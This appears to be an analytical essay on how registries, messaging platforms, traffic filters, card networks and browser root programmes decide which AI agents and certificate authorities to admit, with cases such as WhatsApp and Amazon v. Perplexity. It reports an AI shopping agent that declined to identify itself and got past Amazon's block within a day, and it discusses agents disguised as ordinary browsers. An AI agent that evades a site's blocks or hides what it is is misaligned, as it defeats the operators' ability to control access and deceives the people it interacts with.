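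The MCP Registry has much lighter admission checks. It lists MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how the registry checks publishers. A publisher signs in through GitHub, a code-sharing site. To list a server under a company's web domain, the publisher must also prove that it controls the domain by adding a record to the domain's settings. The registry does not host or scan the code, which stays on other sites that have their own security checks.

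For example, a listing under the ledger firm's domain would show that someone who controls the domain published the tool, but not that the tool was safe to use with the company's accounts.

The table compares Apple's store with OpenAI's directory, as its rules stood when it opened, and with the MCP Registry.

| | Apple's App Store | OpenAI's app directory | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks before listing** | Every app and update | The developer's identity and the app | The publisher's GitHub account and, for some names, its web domain |
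| **Rules of conduct** | Detailed rules on safety, privacy, payments and design | Rules on content, data and what apps may sell | Very few |
| **Grounds for removal** | Mostly fraud and outdated apps; also illegality and government demands | Any reason, without notice | Illegal content, malware, spam or a server that does not work at all |
| **Appeal** | Yes, to Apple | Possible, to OpenAI | Yes, through a public request on GitHub |

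OpenAI's directory is the closest of these to Apple's model, with broad rules and wide discretion to remove an app. The MCP Registry passes the first three tests only weakly, because it sets few rules and its main penalty is to remove a description of software that remains available elsewhere.

Apple publishes figures that let outsiders estimate how often it rejects apps and reverses its decisions. Comparable figures for agent marketplaces would make it much easier to judge how far they regulate developers, because the length and strictness of a store's written rules may not show how often it enforces them or how many products it turns away on vague grounds.

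### Central and federated registries

If one company runs the only registry, it can make an agent disappear from every search by removing it, but no single organisation can do this when many run their own registries.

The MCP Registry is central, but it does not handle most searches itself. Client applications copy its list and serve their own users from the copy, and other organisations can run private mirrors or curated versions (Singh et al.). A company could therefore keep a tool on its private list after the central registry dropped it, or leave out most of what the central registry accepts. The operators of popular curated lists may have more influence over which tools people use than the registry that supplies the data.

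Under Google's A2A protocol, an operator publishes its agent's card at a standard address on its own website. Other agents can look for the card there without a central list, and only the operator can remove it.

The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service spreads its records over many servers. It identifies each record by a code calculated from the record's contents, so any server can host a copy and users can detect changes to it. Deleting one copy has little effect while others remain. The directory also attaches signatures that show who produced a record.

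The NANDA index combines the two approaches. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) calls it a "quilt" of registries. An individual could list an agent directly. A company such as Salesforce could either let people find the agents in its store through the index, or have the index point only to the store and decide for itself which agents to show there. The second option preserves the company's control over admission to its store.

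NANDA also aims to replace agents' descriptions of themselves with signed statements from trusted issuers. For example, an auditor might certify that an expenses agent can read invoices in Polish. The statements would last less than five minutes, so an issuer could withdraw one quickly by not renewing it. This system moves much of the power to whoever decides which issuers to trust. If most relying parties trusted the same three issuers, an agent that none of the three would certify could be in nearly as weak a position as an app that Apple had rejected.

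*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a project that divides the work of admitting and listing agents among separate organisations. Registrars check an applicant's evidence, a "root" service accepts or rejects the entry, and discovery services answer searches. A committee can decide which registrars and discovery services may take part. A discovery service authorised to list manufacturing agents could not automatically list medical ones. This division of roles prevents a registrar from admitting an agent alone, but every entry in a given network still needs the root's approval, so admission is centralised even though the network's operation is federated.

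There is little independent evidence on how these designs perform. Several of NANDA's designers also worked on the comparison by Singh and colleagues, as did three employees of Cisco, which started the AGNTCY project. OpenAgenet has a prototype and a public pilot. None of these designs has yet faced as much fraud as Apple does. Fraud on that scale may be the hardest test for a registry with no single operator, because decentralisation protects honest developers from arbitrary removal but also makes malicious agents harder to remove.

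### The WhatsApp case

A platform can exclude agents without running a store. Businesses use WhatsApp's business interface to connect their software to the messaging service and talk to customers. AI companies also used it to let people chat with assistants inside WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

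On October 15, 2025, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants from the app. The restriction applied to providers that offered AI as their main service, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. A retailer could therefore still have used a chatbot to answer customers' questions about its products. After the change took effect in January 2026, Meta's own assistant was the only general-purpose one left on WhatsApp.

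Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms during its investigation. Meta then exempted Italian users from the ban. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban.

On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the Commission's preliminary view that Meta dominates consumer messaging in Europe and abused that position by closing infrastructure it had previously opened to others. The Commission acted before finishing its investigation because rivals might not have recovered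 from a long exclusion. Its only earlier order of this kind under the same regulation was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land.

Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. The point about cost is reasonable, since a popular assistant could generate many messages. Meta had also argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that rivals did not need WhatsApp. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, which has since been published; MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises it. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta could be fined up to 10% of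 its annual turnover if it does not comply.

Meta's rule was general, and Meta could enforce it by cutting off access. But the rule depended on what kind of company a provider was, not on how its assistant behaved, which makes the ban look more like an attempt to exclude competitors than to regulate agents. A limit on message volume or a safety standard that also applied to Meta AI would have been easier to defend as regulation.

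The case counts against the fifth premise, that public rules do not displace private ones, as does the appeals ruling in Perplexity's favour. General competition law was enough to suspend Meta's terms. But almost eight months passed between Meta's announcement and the Commission's order, and competition law can help only where the platform is dominant or the exclusion harms competition in some other way.

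### How far the comparison with app stores goes

If Microsoft removes a software firm's expenses agent from its marketplace, the firm can no longer reach new customers there. If most of the firm's sales came from the marketplace, the loss could be as serious as removal from the App Store is for a game developer, so the firm would have good reason to follow Microsoft's rules.

The manufacturing company that uses the agent may still be able to run its copy, because the agent's tokens do not depend on the listing. The company can also buy a replacement directly from another firm, or build its own agent and deploy it without any store's approval. An iPhone owner generally has no equivalent choice, because Apple controls the phone's software as well as the store.

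Admission control therefore gives a vendor more power over firms that sell agents than over companies that deploy them. For sellers, the fourth test depends on how many customers they can reach by other routes. Large companies often buy software through their own purchasing departments, so a firm with a good sales team may manage without a marketplace, though a new, unknown firm may not.

A firm that offers its expenses agent as an iPhone app, so that employees can photograph receipts, needs Apple's approval for the app even if the agent runs on another company's cloud. Apple could reject the app over its payment method or its handling of data, and the firm would lose that way of reaching users.

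A company can also adopt the app-store model by choice. If the manufacturing company allows its staff to use only agents from Microsoft's marketplace, Microsoft's listing decisions determine what they can install. The company might adopt this policy because it has nobody to vet agents, and it could reverse the policy at any time. An internal directory of approved agents would give it similar protection and leave the decisions with its own administrators, but the company would have to vet the agents itself.

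## How websites and payment networks decide which agents to accept

The manufacturing company's vendors don't control the toner retailer's website. When the expenses agent reaches it, the retailer decides whether to let the agent in, often using a traffic filter, a service such as Cloudflare's that inspects requests before they reach the site.

Retailers have reason to be careful. Automated systems made about 58% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures in The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic, and the figure covers all automated traffic, including search engines that most retailers welcome.

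Websites have long relied on each program to identify itself. A request usually includes a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software sending the request, but any program can copy another's string. Deepak Gupta's *Verify an AI Agent* (2026), a guide for engineers, points out that people can also forge network addresses and host names.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces this self-description with a digital signature. The agent's operator, meaning the firm that runs it, keeps a private key that creates signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. The process has four steps:

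1. The operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
2. The agent, or the browsing service it runs on, signs each request with the private key and includes the directory's address.
3. The retailer's filter fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The filter applies the retailer's policy, which might be to allow the request, limit it or block it.

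A signed request for a page of toner cartridges might look like this, adapted from an example in Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* with the long codes shortened:

```
GET /toner HTTP/1.1
Host: retailer.example
Signature-Agent: agent1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  keyid="OGMwMzFh...";alg="ed25519";
  created=1711180800;expires=1711180860;
  nonce="a1b2c3d4";tag="web-bot-auth"
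Signature: sig1=:dGhpcyBpcyBh...:
```

The "keyid" tells the filter which public key to use. The "created" and "expires" times, given in seconds, are one minute apart. The specification allows up to 24 hours, but Cloudflare recommends about a minute. "@authority" means that the signature covers the retailer's domain, so a thief who copied the signature could not use it at another shop. In this example, the signature does not cover the page or the contents of an order. The thief might therefore reuse it elsewhere on the same site until it expired, unless the filter detected the repeated "nonce", a random value that should appear only once.

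Checking an agent's signature is a separate step from deciding how to treat the agent. Edge Network's *Verified Agents*, the documentation for another traffic filter, shows a reply that lists whether the signature is genuine and, in a separate entry, the site's policy. In its sample code, the site gives verified agents their own route, admits visitors who appear to be human and blocks unidentified automation. Another site could use the same check but block every verified agent.

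A valid signature, like an Entra identity, proves who sent a request but not that the sender will behave well. An operator could use the same key to sign an order for toner and an attempt to test stolen card numbers. Because the signature identifies the operator, the retailer can complain to the operator, or block it without also blocking everybody who shares its network address.

However, the operator is often not the person giving the instructions. Cloudflare uses "intermediary" for an agent service that many people can direct, and warns that a site may trust the operator but not every user. It is experimenting with passing information about the user to sites. This could let a retailer block one abusive customer of an agent service instead of the whole service, but the retailer would also learn more about who is shopping.

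Gupta reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted Web Bot Auth together, which made it the de facto standard before the internet's main standards body had finished work on it.

### Cloudflare's list of signed agents

Anyone can publish a key, so a valid signature from an unknown operator tells the retailer very little. Cloudflare helps by keeping a directory of bots and agents that it has checked. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* sets three conditions for a "signed agent":

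- an end user generally directs it, rather than a single company;
- the service it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare validates the signatures;
- it complies with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents.

An agent's operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, and Cloudflare decides whether to add the agent to its list of signed agents. Websites that use Cloudflare can then set rules for these agents, such as admitting them or making them pass a further check.

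Agent Community, a website about AI agents, criticises the arrangement as centralised. Operators have to meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare delists an agent when its traffic drops off and relists it when the traffic returns. The site calls this both quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and "gatekeeping in the broader web context".

The traffic threshold could be particularly hard for new agents to meet, because they may struggle to generate enough traffic if many retailers challenge agents that are not on the list. An agent that companies use mainly at the end of the financial year might also drop off the list every summer.

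Cloudflare presents the category as a way for its customers to apply their own preferences more precisely. That is partly fair, since a retailer can ignore the list. The signatures do not depend on Cloudflare either, because other filters can check them with the same public keys. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) notes that Cloudflare also published a registry format in October 2025. A shared format should make it easier for other organisations to publish their own lists. But those lists help an excluded agent only if retailers use them, and a small shop that bought a filter to avoid this kind of work is unlikely to compare them.

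For agent operators, Cloudflare's list of agents passes the first two tests for a de facto regulator, because Cloudflare sets a general policy and monitors the traffic. The fourth test is easier to pass here than it was for identity providers, because an agent operator cannot choose a different filter for a retailer's website, whereas a company that dislikes Okta's rules can look for another provider. The list may not pass the third test, because removal harms an operator only if many sites treat listed agents better than others. Cloudflare could resolve this doubt by publishing how many sites do so and how many applications it rejects.

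### Admitting agents without naming them

Signatures that name the operator make it easy for a site to single out one company's agents, perhaps because that company is a competitor. They can also help sites track people if an agent has only a few users. Two proposals are designed to let a site tell welcome visitors from unwelcome ones without learning who sent each request.

The larger project is Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced on June 22, 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the shopping platform Shopify. It aims to replace compulsory logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. A browser would instead give the site an anonymous token showing that the visitor is a person or an authorised bot. Doug Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* describes PACT as still a design proposal, though a related system from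 2018, Privacy Pass, already helps users of the privacy browser Tor avoid constant CAPTCHAs.

PACT builds on Privacy Pass. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The browser satisfies an issuer, an organisation that gives out tokens, that its user is legitimate. The user might solve one puzzle, for example.
2. The browser creates a random token and "blinds" it, which means disguising it mathematically.
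3. The issuer signs the disguised token without seeing what is underneath.
4. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves the signature intact, and later gives the token to a shop.
5. The shop checks the issuer's signature and lets the visitor in.

The shop learns that an issuer approved the visitor but not who the visitor is. Even if the shop sends the token back, the issuer cannot match it to the person who requested it, because the issuer saw only a masked version when it issued the token.

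Mozilla's *PACT* explains why the designers wanted to avoid device attestation, in which a device proves to a site that it runs approved software on trusted hardware. Google proposed a version called Web Environment Integrity and abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control because the organisation vouching for the device would have decided which operating systems were acceptable, and each site would have decided which browsers to admit. If sites had admitted only browsers on an approved list, building a new browser would have become nearly impossible.

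A milder form of the same problem could affect PACT, because somebody still has to choose the issuers and set the conditions for getting a token. A few issuers that most shops trusted could shut out any agent they did not approve, as with the NANDA index. rud.is' *PACT* (2026), a critical blog post, warns of "another trust oligopoly". That worry is reasonable because the partners include the makers of three major browsers and a large traffic-filtering company. But their support is also the project's main strength, since a site has little reason to accept tokens that most of its visitors cannot obtain. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* points out that one earlier token system appeared only in Apple's Safari, and another never won the support of several browser makers.

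The smaller proposal, a draft called *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), deals only with bots. It describes a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. It also covers traffic that a site wants only up to a limit. A site cannot count requests from a sender it cannot identify, but anonymous systems can still limit requests by rationing tokens. For example, if each approved bot received 100 single-use tokens an hour, none could make more than 100 requests, and the site would not need to know which bot had used which token.

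Both proposals hide the sender from the site, which would make it harder to deal with a bad agent. A retailer that saw 50 fraudulent orders could not tell from the tokens whether they came from one operator or 50. It might have to ask whoever approved the bots to investigate, or reject everyone with the same approval. An organisation would still have to decide who qualifies, and it would also have to do much of the policing. It could become as powerful as Cloudflare is now through its list.

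### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

After the retailer admits the expenses agent, the agent still has to pay. Card networks want to recognise agents at checkout because a bank that sees an unusual purchase has to work out whether the customer, an agent or a thief made it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests to the retailer, and the signature indicates whether the agent is only browsing or intends to pay. Retailers check the signature against keys for agents Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of the customer's card number, within limits the customer has agreed to.

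Both schemes let a card network influence which agents can shop. A retailer can block an agent only on its own site, but a card network's refusal could shut the agent out of every shop that relies on the scheme. Tusikov found payment companies using similar power against sellers of counterfeit goods.

For now, an agent may be able to avoid the schemes by typing the customer's card number into an ordinary checkout page. The networks would gain considerably more influence if banks began to decline such purchases or retailers had to bear more of the losses from them.

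### Amazon v. Perplexity

All these methods work only if an agent identifies itself or obtains a token. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned an agent whose developer chose not to have it do so. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant also relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

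Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it.

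Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, accusing it of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued on November 4 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. Amazon does have a commercial interest in the outcome, since it earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and an agent that goes straight to the right toner cartridge may never show the customer the sponsored ones. But Amazon could still be right that an agent entering customers' accounts should identify itself.

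On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity, while the case continued, from using AI agents in Amazon's systems or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had ruled against a company that kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook objected.

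The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and kept it on hold during the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in filing a brief supporting Perplexity. Digital Content Next, which represents publishers, supported Amazon.

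### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court vacated the injunction on August 4, becoming the first federal appeals court to consider how hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Its view that the shopper, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's site rested on three points, which SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out:

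- The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person. The assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but this alone does not amount to entry.
- Courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have made shoppers criminally liable for using Comet, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

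The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because it mainly concerned whether the company had permission, not who had gained access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant made shopping worse, but the court expected dissatisfied shoppers to blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" and to the evidence before them about how the assistant used Amazon.com. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

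The table shows where the ruling leaves a site that wants to keep an agent out.

| Method | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Sue the developer under hacking law | Unlikely to succeed against a tool that works like Comet |
| Use hacking law against the shopper | Undecided, but the judges were reluctant to expose shoppers to it |
| Enforce the site's terms against the shopper | Still available |
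| Sue the developer under contract or other civil law | Undecided |
| Block the agent by technical means | Outside the ruling |

A different kind of agent might produce a different result even under hacking law. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says the opinion invites courts to look closely at what a developer does to help its users. A developer that did too much could become the legally responsible party. He compares the case to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets.

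Comet may have benefited from running on the shopper's own machine. The manufacturing company's expenses agent and many of the agents that Cloudflare lists run in the cloud, so the operator's computers contact the retailer. A court could still treat such an agent as the customer's tool, but it would be harder to argue that only the customer had entered the site.

Amazon asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their decision should not dominate an area with so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on September 10.

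### Keeping agents out by contract

Amazon soon turned to contract law. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had agreed to. In an amended complaint filed against Perplexity the next day, Amazon also relied on contract law and accused the company of misleading the Ninth Circuit. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

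Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker when the agent acts like an ordinary customer and the site bears no extra cost, but stronger if agents give shoppers wrong information about prices or returns and the site has to handle the complaints.

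Amazon's terms include a section on agents, which requires an agent to name itself in the user-agent string of every request, for instance as "Agent/ExpensesBot". The agent may not imitate human typing or browsing, complete CAPTCHAs or get round attempts to block it. It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and stop using Amazon if Amazon tells it to.

Most of these are general rules of conduct that an agent could follow and still shop, so they resemble regulation. The rule about stopping is different because Amazon can apply it to an agent that has obeyed all the others. A site that used this power only against agents that stole passwords or overloaded its servers would be enforcing standards, but using it against every rival's agent would exclude competitors, much as Meta did on WhatsApp.

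Contract law is a less convenient way to block shopping agents than hacking law. The injunction would have stopped every Comet user at once by binding one company, Perplexity. Terms of service most clearly bind the shoppers who accept them, and few retailers want to sue their own customers. Amazon does not need to sue if it can close a shopper's account. Since August 14, 2026, a customer challenging the closure would usually have to go to individual arbitration, which sets no precedent. The PPC Land article contrasts this with the Perplexity case, which produced a published ruling that other developers and shoppers can cite.

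Websites can use technical measures to block agents quickly and without a court order, but the results so far are mixed. Amazon itself says the barrier against Comet lasted less than a day. The block on Muse shows that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself, but it is too early to say whether the block will last. If hacking law poses no threat, a developer risks less by releasing a new version each time a site blocks the old one. The site may respond with stricter checks, which could also catch people who browse in unusual ways.

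Congress could decide when a site may refuse a customer's agent. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in 2026, would establish a federal framework for agents that serve consumers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

An agent that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth is the easiest kind to block, because every request identifies it. Operators still have a good reason to adopt the system if a retailer gives signed agents faster service or more requests per minute. But if large sites use the signatures mainly to turn competitors away, a developer may do better by making its agent look like an ordinary shopper's browser, as Perplexity did.

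## Browser trust lists and certificate authorities

Web Bot Auth lets a website check who sent an agent. Browsers have long done a similar check on websites. When the finance manager visits the toner retailer's site, the browser confirms that it has reached the real retailer and not a thief's copy. A few makers of browsers and operating systems decide which certificate authorities the browser trusts to vouch for a site's identity, and they have used this power against some large companies.

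### How a browser checks a website

The retailer identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that links its web address to a public key. It gets the certificate from a certificate authority, which may be a company, a government or a non-profit body. The process usually works as follows:

1. The retailer creates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public one to an authority.
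2. The authority checks that the retailer controls the web address, for example by asking it to publish a code there.
3. The authority signs a certificate that contains the address, the public key and an expiry date.
4. When the finance manager visits, the site sends the certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The browser checks the address, the date and the signature, which must lead back to an authority on the browser's list.

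If a check fails, the browser shows a warning in place of the shop, and many shoppers will presumably go elsewhere.

An authority on the list can generally vouch for any website, including one that already has a certificate from another authority. A thief who takes over a single authority can therefore impersonate almost any site. A retailer that chooses its own authority carefully can still be at risk if another authority is careless.

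A root programme is a browser or operating system maker's process for deciding which authorities its software trusts. Authorities and browser makers vote on minimum standards, called the Baseline Requirements, in a voluntary body called the CA/Browser Forum. Each root programme, rather than the Forum, decides which authorities appear on its list, and it can set stricter rules than the Forum's.

### How many lists there are

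Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Your Roots*, looked at the 200 most common browsers and other programs in a ten-minute sample of web traffic. They could trace the trust lists of 77%, all to three root programmes: Mozilla's (34%), Apple's (23%) and Microsoft's (20%). The percentages count kinds and versions of software, not users. Mozilla's share was the largest because Android and many versions of Linux copied its list.

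Google has since given Chrome its own list, which brings the number of major programmes to four. Chrome does not use that list on iPhones because Apple's policies prevent it.

The lists differ considerably. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) found that Microsoft's included 133 organisations, 69 of which appeared on none of the other major lists. Many of these were government bodies. Programmes also do not always remove the same authorities. Ma and colleagues found that Microsoft still trusted the French authority Certinomis more than 600 days after Mozilla had removed it for serious failings.

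People can also add authorities to their own computers. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that online banking software in South Korea commonly does this. The manufacturing company could create its own authority for internal systems and set its staff's computers to trust it. The retailer cannot do this because it does not control its customers' computers.

### Three removals

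In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, dates the break-in to June 17 and the first false certificate to July 10. The investigation identified 531 false certificates. Attackers used one for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

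DigiNotar detected the break-in on July 19 and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google, which became public on August 28. Mozilla and Microsoft began removing DigiNotar from their trust lists the next day. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for the removal: DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the false certificates, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were already using them.

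The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services, and had to ask two American organisations, Mozilla and Microsoft, for time to keep its websites working. Mozilla exempted the government's certificates, then dropped the exemption when the government withdrew its assurance that they were safe. Microsoft delayed one update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace certificates, according to *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011).

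Symantec, a much bigger authority, lost its place because of poor supervision. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that a public post that January drew attention to some questionable certificates. It then emerged that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations.

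Google debated its response in public. Under its first proposal, it would have begun rejecting Symantec's oldest certificates in June 2017, according to a summary by the SANS Internet Storm Center. The final plan gave websites until about April 2018 to replace certificates issued before June 2016, and until about October 2018 to replace the rest. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

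Google removed Entrust from its list of trusted authorities in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, based on publicly disclosed incident reports. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Both accounts could be true, because Google did not allege a break-in and was judging whether Entrust followed the rules and corrected its mistakes. An authority that handles small errors badly may also handle a break-in badly, as DigiNotar did.

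Apple and Mozilla stopped trusting new Entrust certificates within three weeks of Google's cut-off, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers.

The table shows how browser makers gave websites more time in the later cases.

| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cause** | A break-in that it did not report to browser makers | Poor supervision of partners | Repeated failure to follow rules and improve |
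| **Notice from Google or Mozilla** | Almost none | About 7 months for the oldest certificates and 13 for the rest | About 4½ months |
| **Certificates already in use** | Stopped working | Websites had to replace them | Worked until they expired |

Entrust's customers could keep using their existing certificates until they expired because Chrome rejected only those issued after November 11, 2024. But an authority could try to avoid such a cut-off by backdating certificates. Mozilla discovered in 2016 that the Chinese authority WoSign had done this to get round a deadline.

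Chrome therefore relied on dates from Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which the browser can check. Website owners can also search the logs for certificates they never requested. If browsers had required logging in 2011, Google might have found the false DigiNotar certificate weeks earlier.

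Each Certificate Transparency log accepts certificates only from authorities on its own list. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020) found that none of the Google and DigiCert logs that Apple trusted accepted certificates from every authority on Apple's list, although Apple required them to.

A reader commenting on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement objected that one organisation should not be "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This answer works better for users than for certificate authorities, which cannot choose the browsers people use to visit their customers' sites.

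Root programmes meet all four tests for a de facto regulator of certificate authorities. They set general rules, monitor compliance through audits and public reports, and can remove an authority that breaks the rules. An authority that sells certificates for public websites cannot realistically do without these programmes.

### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

In 2019 the Forum voted on a Google proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about a year. At the time, an authority could reuse its checks on a website for 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825. An error could therefore persist for 1,650 days, about four and a half years.

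All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the certificate authorities voted 20 to 11 against, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The proposal failed because it needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes. Explaining Entrust's no vote in *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) complained that nobody had produced a full analysis of the security benefits, and cited a poll in which 81% of the DigiCert customers who responded opposed the change. The work that browser makers were proposing would fall to website owners, and 70% of the poll's respondents said they had no automated way to replace certificates.

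Apple imposed the limit anyway, telling the Forum in February 2020 that it would enforce a maximum of 398 days through its own root programme for certificates issued from September 1. Google's representative supported the move, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020).

Coclin (2020), in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, explains that Apple would reject longer certificates in its software and also treat issuing one as a policy violation, which could lead it to stop trusting the authority. Some members had thought that Apple would only reject the certificates. In that case, an authority could still have sold a two-year certificate to a website with no Apple users. Under the policy, Apple could have removed the authority from its list for that sale. Apple was therefore regulating what authorities sold,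 as well as deciding what its own software accepted.

In 2025 Apple proposed reducing the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days by March 2029. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that took part voted in favour (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025)). The first stage has taken effect. SSL.com, a certificate authority, has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026 and will reduce this to 100 days in March 2027, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

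At least six authorities that had opposed the 2019 proposal voted for a much stricter one in 2025: Asseco, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. Three other former opponents, including Entrust, abstained. They may have come to accept the security argument, or automation may have made frequent renewal cheaper. They may also have concluded that Apple would impose the limit whatever they did. The results do not show which reason mattered most.

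From 2029, the new schedule will let an authority reuse its check on a web address for only 10 days. An outdated check could then affect certificates for at most 57 days (10 plus the certificate's 47-day lifetime), compared with 1,650 under the 2019 rules. But a website will have to renew its certificate about eight times a year, which is easy with automated software but tedious for a small retailer that does it by hand.

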